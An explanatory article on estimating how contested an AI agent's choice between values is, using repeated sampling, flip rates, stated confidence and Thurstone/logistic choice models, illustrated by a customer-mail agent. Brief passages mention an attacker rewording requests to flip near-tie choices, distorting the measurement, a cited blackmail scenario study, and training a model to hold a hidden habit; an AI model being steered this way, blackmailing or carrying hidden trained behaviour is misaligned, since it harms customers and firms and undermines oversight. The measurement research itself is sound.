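# Measuring How Contested an AI Agent's Choice Is: Sampling Disagreement, Flip Rates and Stated Confidence

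## Why an outsider would measure how close an AI's choice was

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a mailbox or a database. Developers train these models towards several values at once, and sometimes two of those values favour different actions almost equally strongly. The margin of a choice is how strongly the model favours one option over the other, relative to the noise in its choices. A choice with a margin close to zero is a near-tie. People outside the company that built the model usually see only which option won, but they can estimate the margin, mostly by asking the model again in various ways.

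Suppose a firm lets an AI agent answer its customer mail. A customer writes about a kettle, and the agent finds in the firm's records that the switch on that kettle model wears out early. Honesty is a reason to tell the customer now, and deference is a reason to ask the manager first, which would keep the customer waiting for a day. The firm's instructions do not cover the case, and the agent gives the two values nearly equal weight. It tells the customer. The next morning the manager finds the sent message in the log, but cannot tell from it whether the agent would send it in 99 runs out of 100 or in 55.

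### How a distribution becomes one answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token the network computes a number, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard rule that turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

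Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

In a simplified version of the mail case, the agent must reply with the single word TELL or ASK. Suppose the logits are 2.2 for TELL and 2.0 for ASK, with every other token negligible. With these logits, the model answers TELL 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.2, and 88% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, it answers TELL on practically every run. A low temperature can therefore make a near-tie look unanimous, so anyone who reports how often a model picked an option should also report the temperature.

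Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the randomness, as Anthropic warned customers in its 2025 API reference. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to how providers serve their models. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different processors. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in 2025, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. Such fluctuations can reverse a near-tie even at temperature zero, but they don't change a lopsided choice.

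An observer can learn very little from one answer about how close an agent's choice was. Say the observer thinks the mail agent is equally likely to be one that answers TELL 99% of the time or one that does so 55% of the time. After seeing it answer TELL once, the observer should put the odds at only about 64 to 36 in favour of the 99% agent.

Real agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, and each token depends on the ones before it. A run that happens to open with the customer's interest in knowing may build towards TELL, while one that opens with the manager's authority may build towards ASK. In both runs, the probability of the final word may be close to 1 by the time the model reaches it, because the draw that decided the choice came many sentences earlier. Even someone who could read that probability would have to rerun the agent from the start to learn how close the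 choice was.

### What an outsider can see

Anyone who can use a model can see the text it produces. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the weakest kind of access to a trained model and the minimum an auditor should have. It also notes that querying an AI system repeatedly is straightforward, and most outside measurement of how close a choice was depends on that. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. They wanted auditors also to have white-box access to weights and internal activations, and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training methods and the developer's own test results.

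Some providers return token probabilities on request, which give an outsider more information than text alone but less than full internal access. Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and 23% returned probabilities, for between 5 and 20 candidate tokens at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the commercial providers with this option, but cautions that some endpoints for reasoning models may restrict it. Access can also depend on the interface. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports getting token probabilities for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service but not through Google's native Gemini interface.

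*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities, where available, may give a good approximation of how often each answer would appear over many identical queries. A single request could then reveal the 55–45 split in the one-word version of the mail case. This works when the answer is a single token, but not when it is a letter to a customer. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains that longer outputs are difficult because providers return probabilities only along the sequence the model wrote, not along others it might have written.

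Internal states are the rarest source of evidence about how close a choice was. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, describes probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Probes need little compute to run at every step an agent takes, and there is evidence that activations carry information about reliability that the output lacks. But probes require white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for many deployed agents.

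Some providers have also narrowed what an ordinary customer can adjust. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that any non-default temperature returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same can happen on Claude Haiku 5.5. An outsider can therefore measure these models only at the provider's setting. For the mail agent that is arguably the right setting, since the firm has no other. Other restrictions hinder measurement more. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers cannot switch off that model's reasoning, the interface omits the reasoning text by default, and the model may decline a request to reproduce it in the reply. Customers also cannot force the model to use a tool, so an auditor who gives the agent one tool for writing to the customer and another for asking the manager has to allow for runs in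 which it uses neither.

Replaying a run with small changes has also become harder. If an auditor records a run on Claude Fable 5.2, rewords the customer's original email and sends it back with the later reasoning blocks, the request fails, according to the release notes. The auditor can start a new run with the reworded email, but then everything after it can vary too.

With text alone, three signals remain available:

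- Sampling disagreement is the variation in the choice when an observer runs the identical request many times.
- The flip rate is the fraction of reworded requests on which the choice differs from a reference choice.
- Verbalized confidence is a level of certainty that the model states when someone asks for it.

These signals differ a good deal in how much compute they take. Lin and colleagues estimate that asking for a stated confidence takes roughly as much as a single run, whereas sampling takes one run per sample. Rewording also takes multiple runs, and someone has to write the new wordings and check that they don't change the facts. When an agent works through a long sequence of steps before it reaches the choice, an observer may choose a signal based on how much compute it takes.

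### Who wants to know

The firm that runs the mail agent has the most ordinary reason. It cannot have a manager approve every message, and it would like to refer the close choices to a person and let the others through. Closeness alone does not settle which ones to refer, though. Lin and colleagues use a quantity from earlier work, the intervention advantage:

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

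In this expression $h$ is everything that has happened in the run so far, $i$ is an intervention such as pausing to ask a human, and $U$ is how well the task turns out. The intervention is worth making when the expected gain outweighs its drawbacks. In the paper's example, which fits the mail case, an agent that opens the wrong file can close it again, but one that emails the wrong recipient may not be able to undo the mistake. Two choices with the same margin can therefore deserve different treatment. A near-tie over telling a customer about a fault is probably worth the manager's time, since the firm cannot take the message back, while a near-tie over the order of two paragraphs in a draft is not.

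One of the mail agent's two options is already to ask the manager, so a firm that refers every near-tie of this kind to a person has in effect decided all of them in favour of deference. The firm may well want that, but it is a decision about values, and the firm should not treat it as a neutral safety measure.

An auditor may want to check whether a test result supports a general claim about a model. Suppose a developer reports that its model puts honesty towards customers ahead of deference, and cites a test in which the model told the customer. If the model would have asked the manager in 45 of 100 repetitions, the report presents one sample from a distribution as a trait. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, criticize much of the existing work on moral judgment for this, because evaluations tend to use one way of asking and treat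 the resulting verdict as a property of the model. They gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and varied the wording, the narrator's point of view and the instructions. Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed least often, while those that blamed no one changed most often. The instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases.

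An attacker is interested in those same cases, because a choice near a tie takes little effort to change. In one dilemma from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, knowing that caffeine had made her severely anxious before. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched to blaming him.

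Such an addition is a cue, a short piece of text that favours one option. This one was meant to clear the man but had the opposite effect. An attacker who finds a near-tie has found a verdict that is easy to change, but may still have to experiment to learn which way a given sentence pushes it. A model close to a tie will also sometimes change its verdict on an unaltered request, so a single changed verdict cannot show that the new sentence was responsible. To find out, someone has to repeat the unaltered request and count how often the verdict changes anyway.

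Someone attacking the mail agent might be a customer who wants a written admission of fault and tries different closing lines until one produces it. Both the firm and this customer would like a list of the agent's near-ties, the firm to guard them and the customer to exploit them. Someone who knows how the firm measures closeness may also try to distort the measurement.

### When there is no right answer to check against

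Most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty come from work on factual questions, where an answer key exists. Under the usual definition, given by Lin and colleagues, a model's confidence is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. In symbols, $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$, where $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* checked this on claims already known to be true or false, by comparing the probabilities a model reported with how often it was right.

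The mail agent also faces factual questions, such as whether the switch on a customer's kettle will fail within a year. If the agent says 80% for a thousand kettles, the firm can wait a year and count the failures. But waiting does not supply the missing correct answer, $Y$, when the agent must choose between telling the customer now and asking the manager first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment, so researchers cannot dismiss a model's sensitivity to wording as noise around a true value.

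An observer can check whether an agent's stated confidence matches its behaviour. If the agent says that it only slightly favours telling, and then tells in 55 of 100 runs, its statement describes its behaviour well. That result does not show whether telling was right, and neither would telling in 99 of 100 runs. On a factual question with one correct answer, disagreement between runs is a sign of error because contradictory answers cannot all be right. In a value conflict, however, both options may be acceptable, and Lin and colleagues note that differences in an agent's actions may be harmless variation among equally valid ones.

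In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. The mail agent may waver because honesty and deference are balanced, or because it cannot tell whether the fault report is genuine or whether the manager has already seen it. These causes produce the same divided answers when seen from outside, but they call for different remedies. Lin and colleagues warn that a method that combines different sources of uncertainty into one number cannot by itself show which response is right. An agent that lacks knowledge has reason to look something up, and one with an ambiguous request has reason to ask what the sender meant, but searching the firm's records will not settle how much honesty should count against deference.

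An observer can partly separate uncertainty about the facts from conflict between values by stating the facts in the request, for instance that the fault is confirmed and that the manager has not heard of it. If the answers then agree, the agent had mostly been unsure of the facts. If they still differ, the conflict between values is the more likely cause, though uncertainty about some unstated fact may also contribute. The firm can also remove the conflict by writing a rule, for instance that staff must clear every fault notice with the manager first. The agent's choice then has a right answer, at least by the firm's standard, and the observer can score the agent's confidence as they would for any other question with a right answer.

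## The margin: how far apart two options are

A mail agent that tells the customer in 55 of 100 runs is closer to a tie than one that does so in 99. Measuring how much closer requires a scale for the two options and a rule that links the distance between them to their choice shares, the fractions of repeated samples in which the model picks each option. Psychologists and economists have long used such rules, which they call random utility models.

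In a random utility model, every option has a fixed strength. For each choice, random noise raises or lowers each strength, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) traces the idea to Louis Thurstone, who introduced it in 1927 for comparisons between two items. The noise almost never reverses the order when one option is much stronger, but it decides many of the choices when the two are nearly equal.

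### Two formulas for the choice share

Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average strength of A minus the average strength of B, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their noisy strengths. If the two noises are independent with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, then $\sigma^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$. The function $\Phi$ gives the fraction of a standard normal distribution below a given value, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50%.

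The second common formula replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which has slightly heavier tails:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/s}}$$

The gap $\Delta$ is again the strength of A minus the strength of B. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation. The scale $s$ is the model's decisiveness, the width of the zone around a tie in which its choices are mixed. As the gap moves from $-s$ to $+s$, the share of A rises from 27% to 73%, so a smaller $s$ makes the switch from B to A sharper. The margin is the ratio $\Delta/s$, or $\mu/\sigma$ in Thurstone's version, where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation.

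The logistic formula is exact when a language model draws a single token. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that such a draw is a logistic random utility model, with the logits as strengths and the temperature as the scale of the noise. In the one-word version of the mail case, the two logits differ by 0.2, so the margin is 0.2 at a temperature of 1 and 2 at a temperature of 0.1. When an agent reasons first, the reasoning also varies by chance, and the temperature no longer equals $s$.

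### From a share back to a margin

An observer sees shares and wants margins, so the formulas have to run backwards. For the logistic version, the margin is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\frac{\Delta}{s} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the choice share. A share of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 and a margin of 0.41. A share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and a margin of 2.20. Thurstone's version uses the inverse of $\Phi$ instead. Men, Hosu and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification*, apply it to crowd workers' votes on pairs of images to recover quality scores.

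| Choice share | Logistic margin | Thurstone margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

Over most of this range, the logistic figure is 1.6 to 1.7 times the other, so the choice of formula matters little as long as the observer states which one they used.

Both formulas stretch the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logistic margin, but going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. At 100% the margin is infinite. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the same problem in sports, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite rating unless the statistician adds a correction. An agent that told the customer in all ten runs has a finite margin, but ten runs are too few to show how large it is.

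### What one share cannot separate

A share determines only the ratio of gap to noise. A gap of 0.04 with $s = 0.1$ gives a margin of 0.4, and so does a gap of 0.2 with $s = 0.5$. Both produce a share of 60%, so more repetitions cannot show which combination of gap and noise describes the agent, which statisticians call an identification problem.

Although the two agents' shares are identical, the difference in their gaps matters when someone adds a cue. Suppose a closing line in the customer's email moves each gap by 0.1 towards asking the manager. The first agent's gap falls from 0.04 to −0.06, which reverses its usual choice, and it now tells the customer only 35% of the time. The second agent's gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and it still tells the customer 55% of the time, only slightly less than before.

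An observer needs a second measurement, in some outside unit, to separate the gap from the noise. One method is to add a sweetener, which means improving one option in steps until the choice switches. In the mail case, this could mean varying how long the customer must wait for the manager. Suppose the agent tells 60% of the time when the wait is 24 hours and 50% when it is 20. If every hour counts equally, the original gap is worth 4 hours of waiting, and $s$ is 4 divided by 0.41, or about 10 hours. Another agent with the same 60% might reach 50% only when the wait is down to 4 hours, so its gap is worth 20 hours and its $s$ is about 50 hours.

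Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this kind of procedure to measure how language models discount the future. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a later sum between $500 and $30,000, then fitted a logistic curve to the answers. The curve's midpoint is the later sum at which the model is indifferent between the two options. The curve's steepness gives $s$ in dollars, though the researchers needed only the midpoint.

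Buchanan and Foster took their outside unit from finance. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and estimated how strongly each attribute affected the choice. All else equal, one extra percentage point of return raised the log-odds of choosing a portfolio by 1.48 in Gemma 4 (31B) and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 (8B). If two portfolios differed only by that point, Gemma would pick the higher-return one 81% of the time and Llama 51%. Measured in returns, $s$ is about 0.7 percentage points for Gemma and 26 for Llama.

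A sweetener does not always produce a switch. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off in which one side grew steadily more intense. Only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off showed a statistically significant link between intensity and choice, and only 15 had a switching point within the range tested. Where the choice doesn't respond to the sweetener, the observer can still measure how often the model picks each option, but can't express the gap between them as an amount of sweetener.

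Graded answers could also serve as a second measurement. The observer asks whether the preference between A and B is strong, mild or absent, instead of forcing a choice. Cattelan describes models that place thresholds along the scale, so that a respondent answers "strong preference" when the difference between the options, plus noise, exceeds the top threshold. Comparing two agents this way assumes that both use "strong" for the same size of gap. Cattelan notes that human respondents may use only some of the available grades, and a language model may likewise call every preference mild.

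The identification problem also affects comparisons between fitted scales. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares one model's preferences under several personas. Each fit does not fix the scale's zero point or unit, so the researchers rescaled every persona's utilities before comparing them.

### Where the models misread an agent

Both formulas assume that the options lie on one scale, that the noise is independent across options or occasions, and that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Real agents can break all three assumptions, and the fitted margins are then misleading in different ways.

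Suppose the mail agent picks one of two rules at random for each run and follows it throughout. It puts honesty first in 60% of runs and deference first in the other 40%. It therefore tells the customer in 60% of runs, which gives a margin of 0.41, even though the two options weren't close in any single run. Shortening the wait by a few hours would leave the share at 60%, because neither rule depends on the wait.

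A third option can reveal such an agent. Suppose it can also send the customer a brief holding note. The honesty rule ranks telling first, the note second and asking third, while the deference rule reverses that order. Telling then beats the note 60% of the time, and the note beats asking 60% of the time. A logistic model adds the two margins and predicts that telling beats asking 69% of the time, but it actually does so 60% of the time. With enough samples, an observer could detect the discrepancy.

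Cyclic preferences cause the opposite error, making lopsided choices look like near-ties. An agent might pick telling over the note, the note over asking, and asking over telling, each time with a share of 90%. Each comparison alone gives a margin of 2.20. But on a single scale the three gaps must add up to zero around the loop, so the best fit gives all three options the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. Economists also worry about cycles because a trading partner could exploit them to extract money from the agent's owner, as Buchanan and Foster point out. In their portfolio test such cycles were rare. When two comparisons implied a ranking, the third agreed with it in every case for GPT-4o and in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest score of the twelve.

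The margin also depends on how the observer counts refusals. Suppose an agent tells the customer in 9 runs, asks the manager in 1 and refuses to do either in 90. If the observer drops the refusals, the share of telling is 90% and the margin is 2.20, so the choice looks settled. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead counts each unusable reply as half a choice for each option. Under that rule, the share is 54% and the margin is 0.16, so the choice looks close.

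The method of counting "no preference" answers matters much less when few respondents give them. Cattelan reanalyses a survey in which 303 Viennese students compared six universities and could answer that they had no preference. Splitting those answers evenly put London 0.98 above Stockholm, and a model with a separate "no preference" zone put it 1.00 above.

An agent may also refuse to choose because it finds both options bad, rather than because it is indifferent between them. The margin doesn't show this, because paired comparisons have no zero point. As Cattelan notes, two people may give identical answers even if one likes everything on the list and the other dislikes it all.

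Dropping refusals is harmless only if the option to refuse leaves the odds between the other two options unchanged, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two. Every model violated the condition to some degree. Their index equals 1 when the odds don't change, and model averages ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. On a single menu, a score of 0.12 means that the log-odds moved by about 2.7, enough to turn a 60% share into 96% or 9%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. The margin measures that intensity, so an observer should at least keep the menu fixed when comparing margins.

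### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika and colleagues applied Thurstone's model to 500 outcomes, each a short description of a state of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked each model to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They then estimated the average utility and variance of each outcome that best reproduced how often the model chose each outcome over another. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

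The larger models were more coherent by several measures. They were more decisive, which in that paper means higher average confidence in a choice. They also had fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes fell below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. On questions with free-form answers, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

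Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, repeated the procedure on GPT-5.1 with 144 classroom scenarios, asking about each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times. 99.78% of the sampled triples were transitive, and the fitted utilities predicted the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs.

These figures are better evidence about lopsided choices than about near-ties. If three options were exactly tied, single draws would form a cycle a quarter of the time. A rate below 1% therefore implies that few of the sampled triples were close, which is expected when the list includes outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact. The accuracy scores have a similar limit, because both studies count a prediction as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. If the model usually picks an option, fitted shares of 55% and 99% for that option both count as correct.

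Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, condense a whole set of fitted preferences into one number, the μ-decisiveness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|2P(x \succ y) - 1|\,\right]$$

This is the average, over pairs of items $x$ and $y$, of how far the fitted probability lies from an even split. It is 0 if every pair is tied and 1 if every choice is certain, so, unlike $s$, it rises as choices become more certain. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-14B scored 65.3, equivalent to every pair splitting 83 to 17. After researchers trained the model on synthetic documents to give it a hidden habit, the score fell to 33.4, equivalent to a split of 67 to 33. The same training lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 84.8 to 41.6. The identification problem applies here too, because the score would fall whether the training moved the items closer together or made the choices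 noisier.

A good fit may also be less impressive than it looks. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite philosophers who hold that such representations are easy to construct, and argue that preferences should carry over to new cases. They wrote six variants of each of 100 statements from *Utility Engineering*, three better and three worse, and had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one.

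GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41.3% of the resulting seven-step curves with reasoning off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1% and 74.3%. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, since one small dip anywhere along a curve counts as a failure. The results don't show that models choose haphazardly, but they are a reason to test the steps of a sweetener directly instead of predicting them from a fitted scale.

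### Whether forced choice creates the preference

All these fits use prompts that allow only "A" or "B", and critics object that such prompts can make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When the models compared values in the abstract, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, variants of Mistral-3-8B gave a neutral answer in nearly every case.

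The extra answers also changed how well the models' stated values matched their choices in the dilemmas. The match improved when models could stay neutral about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers about abstract values had been noise, and that forced choices in concrete cases carry real information, since otherwise they would not have matched the remaining values so well. When models could be neutral in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because too few decisive answers remained to rank anything.

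Mazeika and colleagues had already replied to the objection. They noticed that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They interpret answering "A" in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and they found that this made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting held-out choices.

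Buchanan and Foster's results fit that reading. When the two portfolios on a menu were identical, several models put almost all their probability on one label. Someone who always lists the options in the same order could therefore get unanimous answers even when the options are exactly tied.

The margin also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose the agent picks telling 95% of the time when it comes first on the list and 10% when it comes second. The average share is 52.5%, which gives a margin of 0.10. Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds instead, which gives a margin of 0.37 and a share of 59%. Averaging shares pulls a model with a strong position habit towards a tie, but averaging log-odds fails when either share is 0% or 100%, which often happens with ten samples.

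The reply works for indifference, which a 50–50 share represents well, but less well for "Depends". A model may answer "Depends" because the prompt leaves out a fact that would settle the matter, or because it treats the options as incomparable. Forcing a choice between two options reduces all three cases to one number.

When the email arrives, the mail agent tells the customer, asks the manager or does neither; it cannot answer "Depends" to a customer. To measure its margin, an observer should record all three outcomes in realistic runs and report separately how often the agent did neither, instead of splitting those runs between the other two.

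## Disagreement across repeated samples

To estimate how often an agent would choose each option, an observer can run the same request many times and count the outcomes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the request. The email, the instructions, the tools, the order of any listed options and the decoding settings all stay the same.
2. Before looking at any results, write a rule that assigns each run to an option, with a separate count for runs that fit none.
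3. Run the request $n$ times, with a fresh start each time so that no run can see what another did.
4. Divide each count by $n$ to get the choice shares, then compute a measure of disagreement.

Suppose the mail agent tells the customer in 9 of 15 runs and asks the manager in the other 6. The majority share, the fraction of runs in which the agent chose the more common option, is 60%. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) uses this fraction as an agreement score for agents that answer questions with search tools.

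Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs picked at random differ. If one option has a share of $p$ and the other $1-p$, it equals

$$2p(1-p)$$

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the runs spread over $k$ options with shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

An option that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. Dividing the sum by $\ln k$ makes the result 1 when the runs spread evenly over all $k$ options. The value of $k$ should include every option the agent had, even those it never chose. If the agent could tell, ask or send a holding note, and its runs split evenly between telling and asking, the normalised entropy is 0.63. Counting only the two options that occurred would give 1.

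| Share of the more common option | Pairwise disagreement | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 49.5% | 0.99 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.08 |

These measures are the same for an agent that tells 60% of the time and one that asks 60% of the time. Pairwise disagreement and entropy also barely change when the split is near even. For a close choice between two options, the share of samples that pick a named option is therefore more useful than either.

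Small samples distort all three measures. If an agent is exactly tied, its average majority share over ten runs is 62%, because whichever option happens to lead counts as the majority. Entropy comes out too low, which also makes choices look more settled than they are. Over ten runs it averages 0.92 for the tied agent instead of 1, and 0.38 for an agent with a 90% share instead of 0.47. Pairwise disagreement is easy to correct by comparing each run only with the others. In the 9–6 example, 54 of the 105 pairs differ, or 51%, whereas putting 60% into the formula gives 48%.

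### Grouping free text by meaning

Assigning runs to options is easy when the agent replies TELL or ASK, but harder when it writes a letter, as real agents do. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. If each distinct wording counted as a separate option, almost every agent would look completely undecided.

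Token probabilities have a similar weakness. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the next token measures how freely the wording can vary, not how uncertain the outcome is. For example, a model may give "Hello" and "Dear" similar probabilities at the start of a letter even when the letter's contents are certain.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy as a remedy in 2023. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues describe the steps in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). The observer draws several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers mean the same if each implies the other. A program usually makes this judgment, comparing each new answer with the existing groups and starting a new group when none fits.

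The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers, so it needs access to those probabilities. A version from 2024 only counts answers, which makes it usable with text alone:

$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{n} \ln \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$, and $k$ is the number of groups observed.

Measured disagreement depends heavily on the rule used to group answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions. Grouping by shared word pairs put all ten answers into one group for 40% of the questions, while grouping by embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, did so for 79%.

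Grouping by meaning also doesn't fit value conflicts very well. A letter that discloses the kettle's fault and one that discloses it and offers a refund do not each imply the other, so semantic entropy separates them, even though both tell the customer about the fault. When the options are known, it is better to classify each run by the option it took. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this in a fictional scenario where an agent could resort to blackmail. Grouping by meaning is still useful when an observer does not yet know what an agent might do.

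Later methods change either the grouping or the calculation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity between answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes Self-Assessment, which turns the groups into options in a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model gives to each. This takes fewer runs, but the option the model picks may differ from what the agent does with a real mailbox.

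Other successors correct for groups that never appeared in the sample. McCabe and colleagues build on a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If $f_1$ of the $k$ observed groups contain only one answer, the estimated total number of groups is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Suppose ten runs of the mail agent produce five disclosures, three questions to the manager, one holding note and one unexplained refund. Then $k$ is 4 and $f_1$ is 2, so the estimate is five kinds of action, one of which has not yet appeared. McCabe and colleagues tested entropy estimates from ten answers against a reference based on 100. The plain counting formula underestimated entropy on average, and their corrected version had the smallest squared error for all five models on all four question sets. *SENECA* (2026) offers another estimator for small samples and notes that studies in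 this field typically use only about ten. These corrections matter most when the possible actions are not fixed in advance. When there are two known options, the main difficulty is that the error bars are wide.

### How many samples it takes

The textbook confidence interval for a proportion has zero width when every run agrees, so it would treat ten identical answers as proof of certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this:

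$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

After ten identical answers, the interval for the other option's share still extends up to 28%, which shows only that the logistic margin is above roughly 1. An agent that tells the customer 90% of the time will do so in all ten runs in 35% of such tests. It takes about 380 identical answers to bring the upper limit for the other option down to 1%.

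Divided results are even less precise. For the 9–6 split, the interval for telling runs from 36% to 80%, which corresponds to a margin between −0.59 and 1.40, so the observer cannot say which option the agent favours or by how much. Even if 60 out of 100 samples favoured telling, the interval would run from 50.2% to 69.1%, which only just excludes a tie.

Mehta gives a cruder guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true share. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 43 percentage points with ten runs and 30 with twenty. The Wilson interval is narrower, extending at most about 26 points either side of its centre with ten runs, but its 95% coverage is approximate.

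Before starting, the observer can work out how many runs are needed to detect a given departure from a tie. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| True share | Runs needed to distinguish it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |
| 90% | 10 |

Halving the distance from a tie roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Comparing two agents takes even more runs because both shares are uncertain. Distinguishing an agent that tells 60% of the time from one that tells 50% of the time takes about 388 runs of each. No number of runs can prove an exact tie, but an even split over about 380 runs gives an interval from 45% to 55%, which is close enough for most purposes.

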